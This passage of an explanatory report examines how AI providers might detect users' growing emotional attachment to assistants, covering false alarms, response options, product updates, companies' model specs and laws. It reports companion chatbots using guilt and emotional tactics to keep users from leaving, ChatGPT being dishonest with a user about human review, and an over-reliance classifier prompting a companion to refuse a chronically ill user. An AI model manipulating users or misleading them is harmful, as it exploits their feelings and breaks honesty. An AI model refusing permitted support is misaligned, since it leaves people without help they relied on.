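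A second stage can remove many false alarms. Suppose a more careful check of each flag confirms 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 5% of the others. That would leave 1,215 correct flags and about 499 false alarms, raising precision from 12% to 71% but lowering recall to 81%.

This works only if the second stage makes different mistakes from the first. If both were language models that mistook the same role-play for real attachment, the second might confirm half the false alarms, and precision would be only about 20%. A second stage that can ask the user or see earlier sessions has a better chance of correcting the first.

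### Who gets flagged wrongly

An overall false alarm rate can hide much higher rates for some groups. Suppose that 5% of users are grieving and a detector wrongly flags 5% of them, compared with 0.8% of everyone else. The overall rate is still about 1%, but a quarter of the false alarms involve grieving users.

The evidence is strongest for lonely and isolated people. They triggered more of the classifiers in the trial, and Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer close contacts were more willing to disclose personal matters to chatbots. Some of these flags might be correct, since isolated people may also be more likely to become attached. To find out, a tester would have to compare lonely people who are attached with equally lonely people who aren't.

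There seems to be almost no direct evidence about grieving people. One of Keeman and Keeman's scripts concerns a recent loss, but they scored only the chatbots' replies. A bereaved user may write at night, repeat the same memories and say that nobody else wants to hear them. A detector could easily classify all of this as growing reliance on the assistant, even though the user might stop a few months later.

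Evidence is also missing for people who write in a second language. Phang and colleagues analysed only English conversations, and most of their platform analysis included only users who had more than 80% of their conversations in English. One of their classifiers detects deeply personal questions from the assistant. Its instructions exclude questions that are part of a task, but in one of the examples that should count, the assistant asks the user to describe an influential person and promises feedback on the answer. That looks like practice for a spoken-language exam, and a learner who did such exercises every day could build up a long record of apparent intimacy.

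How warmly people talk also varies between communities. In parts of England, for example, shop assistants call strangers "love". Phang and colleagues' classifier for affectionate language counts appreciative remarks such as "Thank you for being here", which some people would consider ordinary good manners.

Culture may also affect which cues matter. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a study of reactions to robots by Spatola and colleagues. Among East Asian participants, those with stronger beliefs that objects have spirits were more inclined to attribute thought, but not emotion, to the robots. Among Western participants, the pattern was reversed. Asking what an assistant thinks or feels may therefore mean different things in different cultures, but nobody seems to have measured how this affects a drift detector's errors.

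Fiction is the best-documented source of wrongful flags because many studies have had to deal with role-play. Among chat donors who used Character.AI mainly for entertainment, 78.85% had romantic exploration in their chats. OpenAI's classifiers ignore the content of stories that users want help writing, but that rule doesn't clearly cover users who speak as a character. Testers should include novelists and regular role-players in the test and ask them which of their declarations were sincere.

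### A checklist for judging a claimed detector

1. What did the testers count as a correct answer, and did they ask any users whether it was right?
2. Did they choose the detector's settings on different people from those they tested it on?
3. Did they measure false alarms on complete, real conversations, including affectionate ones that did no harm?
4. What would the precision be at the base rate of the service that plans to use it?
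5. How many people would it wrongly flag over a year of regular checks?
6. How often does it wrongly flag people who are lonely, grieving, writing in a second language or role-playing?
7. Does it do better than counting hours of use or the length of conversations?
8. How late do its slowest warnings come, in days as well as messages?
9. Has anyone tested it again since the provider last changed the assistant?

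## What to do when drift is detected, and the case against looking for it

A provider that detects drift can respond in several ways, from slightly changing the assistant's wording to having an employee read the conversation. Nobody has established when each response is appropriate. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon team that is still "trying to find the right moment to intervene". Because chats are private, the team is working from court documents and simulated conversations. It is considering alerting the user and changing how the chatbot replies.

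### Six responses, from lightest to heaviest

In message 11 of the museum conversation, the user writes, "I was meant to see Dana tonight but I cancelled. I'd rather talk to you." The table shows how each response might be worded at that point, and its downside if the user was only tired.

| Response | How it might read at message 11 | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the assistant's own conduct | "Happy to chat. How was your day?" | A slightly plainer reply |
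| Mentioning other people | "Happy to chat. Is everything all right with Dana?" | May seem nosy |
| Naming the pattern | "You've confided in me more this month, and tonight you cancelled on a friend. How do you feel about that?" | Embarrassment, and the feeling of being watched |
| Suggesting a break | "Shall we leave it there for tonight?" | A rebuff on an evening when the user wanted company |
| Referring to help | "If you've been feeling low, a counsellor could help." | Suggests that the user is unwell |
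| Human review | The user may notice nothing | A stranger reads private messages |

Making the assistant less relationship-seeking is the lightest response and has the best evidence. In Kirk and colleagues' trials, relationship-seeking models increased markers of attachment, so this change should reduce attachment. Chen's instruction not to claim a personal past shows that developers can easily remove some of this behaviour. But a provider could make such changes for everyone without detecting drift. A detector is most useful for choosing which users get the heavier responses, where mistakes do the most damage.

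OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, has examples of the first two responses. In one, a user is lonely one evening. The model sympathises and offers to talk in the acceptable reply, while in the unacceptable one it says it wishes it could hold the user and calls them special. In another, a user is thinking of dropping all their friends because none of them understands. In the acceptable reply, the model says a short break from people can be fine, then asks whether the user has told their friends how they feel.

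The evidence that mentioning other people helps comes mostly from simulations, and Picano and Niyato chose how well protective replies worked in theirs. Asking the user a question is safer than urging them to go, because Dana may be unkind, in which case cancelling was sensible. The assistant also shouldn't assume that an attached user has nobody else. Of the 13 people with AI companions whom Lee and colleagues interviewed, five had human partners, and four of those partners knew about the AI.

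Naming the pattern lets the user correct the detector with information that isn't in the transcript. The user might reply, for example, that Dana has flu. But the remark could also change the relationship. Many of the turning points in Baxter and Bullis's study involved explicit talk about the relationship, and an assistant that starts such a talk is treating itself and the user as having a relationship. There seem to be no published trials of naming the pattern to users.

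Providers usually suggest breaks based on session length. OpenAI, for example, has added gentle reminders during long sessions. These require no judgment about the user, but they would never reach the museum user, whose drift happened over a month of short sessions. In six of the nine, the user sent only one message.

Referral is appropriate when someone is in distress, but message 11 contains no sign of any. Even when a user is in crisis, an assistant violates the 2025 Model Spec if it merely says it isn't a therapist and gives a helpline number. Under the spec, it should acknowledge the person's feelings first, and never change or quit the conversation. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has a related worry about its own model, Claude. The company thinks a rule such as always recommending professional help in emotional conversations can backfire, because a model trained to do this even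 when it doesn't help the person might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person.

OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update, and reports that the update reduced replies falling short of its standards by 65–80%. This shows that training can change how a model responds to distress, but not whether users sought help or felt better.

Human review is the most intrusive response and the hardest to provide. With 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, the example detector from the previous section would flag 11,335 people per million users, most of whom would have nothing wrong. If each case took ten minutes to read, one round of checks would take about 1,900 hours, or a week's work for 47 people. The provider would also have to be honest with users about whether anyone was reading their conversations. ChatGPT was not honest about this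 in the exchange with Allan Brooks that Adler examined.

### When a familiar chatbot turns cold

An assistant that suddenly becomes reserved can hurt someone who has grown attached to it. The best evidence comes from two product updates, which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues treated as natural experiments. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which many users found colder than the model before it.

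Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes how the researchers classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, written in the 30 days before and after each update:

| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

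Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The mental health posts included terms such as "depressed" and "can't cope", though the researchers counted words and did not assess anyone clinically.

The percentages are shares of posts, so they don't measure how many users grieved. People who post about a chatbot are likely to be heavy users, and people with a complaint have a reason to post more. Some of the negative Replika posts may have come from subscribers angry at losing something they had paid for. The researchers point out that the larger rise for Replika fits its focus on intimacy, but OpenAI had also announced its update in advance, and comparing two updates isn't enough to separate the effect of a warning from the effect of a closer relationship.

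Lee and colleagues' participants also found platform changes, such as new guardrails and the retirement of old models, more disruptive than the opinions of the public or of people they knew. A clinical case on the blog of JMIR, a medical publisher, includes a transcript from the morning after an update. A woman called Sofia writes to Stevie, the AI companion she had been writing a story with the night before. The chatbot replies that it is an AI assistant with no memory of earlier chats. When she pleads with it, it says that it can't form relationships and suggests that she contact someone she trusts or a professional, and she answers that it is frightening her.

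That reply is honest and polite, and it contains a sensible referral. For Sofia, it was also the moment when Stevie disappeared. A detector could put individual users through the same experience if an alarm switched the conversation to a more cautious model. OpenAI already reroutes some sensitive conversations to safer models. Switching may be justified in an emergency, but slow drift usually leaves time to keep the familiar tone and change one thing at a time, beginning with the model's claims to have feelings. This suggestion is an inference from what happened after the updates, since none of these studies compared a gradual change with a sudden one.

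### When a chatbot won't let go

In a 2025 working paper on the opposite problem, De Freitas and two colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps. More than a third of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user there. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some described the companion as physically holding the user back.

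The researchers then tested these tactics on about 3,300 American adults. Manipulative replies increased people's engagement after saying goodbye by up to 14 times, though from a low base, since most people stop writing once they have said goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. The tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app.

So a company can harm an attached user by withdrawing suddenly or by pressing them to stay. A provider shouldn't judge its response to drift by whether the user talks to the assistant more or less afterwards. Someone might use the assistant less after a cold reply but be miserable, or use it more after a guilt trip and resent it. If the museum user wrote, "Actually, I might still catch Dana," the assistant's best reply would be something like "Have fun!", with no follow-up question.

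### Most attachment may be harmless

The most basic objection is that there is usually nothing to fix. Impram and Szabo's critical review, described earlier, found no established addiction to chatbots and no attachment in the full psychological sense. De Freitas, who documented the grief, told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient. In a 2024 survey led by Bethanie Maples, 3% of about 1,000 students who used Replika said that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These are self-reports without a comparison group, but a provider that made such a companion more distant would be taking a risk.

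The user cindieknzz makes the objection from experience in *The Same Weights*, which describes reaching for a Claude-based companion that helps with chronic illness and getting a polite refusal. The writer guesses that a classifier meant to detect emotional over-reliance caused it. The essay mainly compares the companion to a mobility aid, which also looks like dependence if you measure only how often someone uses it. The writer accepts that some companions take over people's lives, and proposes asking whether the relationship makes someone more or less able to live their own life.

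That question is better than the one most detectors are built to answer, and it is close to how Nguyen and colleagues define overreliance, by damage and exclusivity rather than affection. But it is hard to answer from a transcript. The museum user's record mentions a cancelled evening but not the other evenings that month, which the user may have spent with friends.

House of Solance fears that companies will treat every deep relationship as drift and correct it back to a baseline. The counterargument is that a provider can detect a change without reversing it, but this is convincing only if some detected changes lead to no action. If every alarm made the AI's replies colder, the provider would be doing what House of Solance fears.

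### A record of someone's feelings

To detect drift over months, a provider has to keep a record of how close each user seems to be to the assistant. This record adds a privacy risk even if the provider already stores the conversations, because anyone with access could sort a column of attachment scores in seconds, whereas searching millions of conversations for lonely people is difficult. An advertiser, a hacker or a divorce lawyer might find the scores more useful than the chats. In the European Union, an inference about someone's mental health may also count as health data, which the law protects more strictly.

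A provider could reduce the danger in several ways:

- It could monitor only the assistant's replies, as Akpinar and colleagues recommend.
- It could compute the scores on the user's own device.
- It could delete old scores, as OpenAI does with its safety summaries, which cover more urgent risks.
- It could show users their own record and let them correct it or switch it off.

Each of these weakens the detector in some way. Deleting scores after a month would erase the nickname and the confidence in message 6 before a slower pattern became visible. If users can switch the detector off, those who most need a warning might be the first to do so.

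The privacy objection also conflicts with the previous one, because a user who doesn't want to be misjudged may want the provider to know more about them, and a user who doesn't want to be watched wants it to know less. cindieknzz wants a system that remembers enough about a person to tell exhaustion from collapse, and argues that continuity makes safety more specific. That system would need to know about the user's illness, family and work. The easiest solution is to ask the user, which gets the missing context without collecting it in advance, but the question can still feel intrusive and the user may not want to answer.

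### Adults and their own choices

Adults may decide that a relationship with an AI is worth any drawbacks it has. People are free to spend their evenings on novels or on friends who are bad for them, and a company would need a good reason to overrule their choice to spend that time with a chatbot. cindieknzz calls refusing them that choice "automated paternalism with a warm voice".

However, a user's approval is not conclusive evidence that a conversation was good for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied how real conversations with AI can undermine people's control over their own beliefs and actions, and found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to do this. The users weren't necessarily wrong, but a thumbs-up after one chat measures how it felt at the time. A year later, the same person might endorse or regret the whole relationship.

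This objection is fairly weak against the lighter responses. Asking about Dana leaves the choice with the user, and so does naming the pattern if the user can tell the assistant to drop the subject. Cutting a competent adult off from a companion against their will, with no sign of danger, is harder to defend. The argument from choice is weaker for children. It is also weaker for anyone whose attachment the company encouraged with manipulative replies, because the company had already interfered with their choice.

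### The same scores can deepen engagement

A provider that can detect growing attachment can also use that knowledge to increase the attachment. *Relationship Management System* (Sedoshkin, 2025) describes a design for something close to this. Sedoshkin, who works at the company Wehead, presents the system as a way to notice and repair strain.

The system places each relationship in one of ten stages, five of "coming together" and five of "coming apart". After every session it scores the user's trust, engagement and depth of disclosure. A user moves from the first stage to the second after at least three sessions with a trust score of 3 out of 10. Reaching the fourth requires a trust score of 6.5 and a disclosure depth of 7. At each stage, the chatbot receives a goal for the next week or so, with tactics and suggested questions for each day.

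It also calculates the risk that the relationship is declining:

risk = 3.0 × fall in trust + 2.5 × fall in engagement + 2.0 × fall in frequency + 1.5 × topics avoided + 1.0 × conflicts

Each term is scaled from 0 to 1, so the maximum risk is 10. The system prepares a "recovery" at 4 and starts one at 6. Suppose the museum user makes up with Dana, starts going out again and hardly opens the assistant. If the falls in engagement and frequency both score 1, the risk is 4.5. If the fall in trust also scores 0.5, the risk reaches 6.0, and the chatbot begins to acknowledge the distance and ask what would help. The system would then be trying to repair a change that a drift detector might record as a good outcome.

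Sedoshkin does include safeguards. The chatbot should never take the conversation deeper than the user does, users can erase its memory or opt out of recovery messages, and in the ninth stage it sends one "win-back" message and no more if the user doesn't reply. But the stated purpose includes improving long-term engagement, and the system uses much the same inputs as a drift detector (disclosure, reciprocity and frequency of use), differing only in how it responds to them.

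OpenAI and Anthropic both say they don't have this aim. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to putting users' benefit ahead of revenue and of time on the site that doesn't benefit them. Anthropic wants to avoid exploiting people's emotions for engagement or revenue. Outsiders can't verify these promises from a chatbot's replies alone. They would need to know which teams can see the scores, and whether anyone uses the scores in training or in deciding when to send a notification.

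### What the companies' own rules ask for

The clearest rule on reliance is in the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec. A section called "Respect real-world ties" forbids the assistant from engaging in any relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human relationships. It is a root-level rule, so neither users nor developers can override it. The section doesn't forbid attachment. When a user confesses romantic feelings, the recommended reply is that such feelings are natural, and fine if they don't affect the user's other relationships or make them withdraw from what matters.

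OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec in October 2026, organised around five values that include human agency and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values in situations their instructions don't cover. This creates a risk of paternalism, which the new edition addresses in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). The model may raise things the user might regret and help them reflect, but it must not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. At message 11, that would allow the model to ask about Dana but not to refuse to talk.

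The new edition also covers how earlier conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An assistant that follows this guidance could use what it remembers about Dana, which is different from keeping a score of the user's attachment. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" these aims.

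Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, similarly treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because they benefit from it and not because they feel compelled to.

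Anthropic and OpenAI both ask their models to use judgment about users' reliance on them, but neither company's document sets up a system for measuring it. Their more concrete measures are mostly for acute danger or for young people. Anthropic's account of protecting users' well-being concentrates on suicide, self-harm, and sycophancy (the tendency to tell people what they want to hear). OpenAI offers parental controls and notifications to parents.

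### What the laws require

Legislators have mostly required companies to respond to suicidal users, and not to dependent ones.

| Rule | Status | Must providers detect self-harm? | Must they detect dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | In force since November 2025 | Yes | No |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Yes, in effect | No |
| China's measures on humanlike AI services | Draft published in December 2025 | Yes | Yes, in the draft |

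New York requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and to refer the user to crisis services. Operators must also tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours while it continues, that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's SB 243 requires chatbot operators to have a published protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services when a user expresses them. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. People harmed by a violation can sue. The closest the bill came to regulating attachment was a restriction on rewards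 designed to keep users engaged, which was in an early version but which legislators removed.

The only part of either state's law that might apply to the museum conversation is the requirement to notify users that they are talking to an AI. California exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service and productivity, and it isn't obvious how to classify a general-purpose assistant that a user has turned into a confidant. The notices also may not suit users who have become attached. The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that reminding isolated people that their companion isn't human could add to their distress.

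The Chinese draft goes much further. It would require providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, while protecting their privacy, and to intervene when they find extreme emotion or addiction. Providers would have to remind users who show signs of overdependence that the content comes from an AI, and suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use. If a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm, a person would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers could not make replacing social contact a design goal, or obstruct a user who wanted to leave an emotional companionship service.

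The ban on obstructing exits targets the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found, and a regulator could check compliance by saying goodbye to an app a few hundred times. The duty to assess dependence is far harder to enforce, because the draft sets no threshold and researchers haven't agreed on one. A cautious provider would have reason to score every user and intervene often, which would lead to many false alarms. The final wording may differ from the draft, and the duty's effect would depend largely on whether that wording specifies what providers should count.
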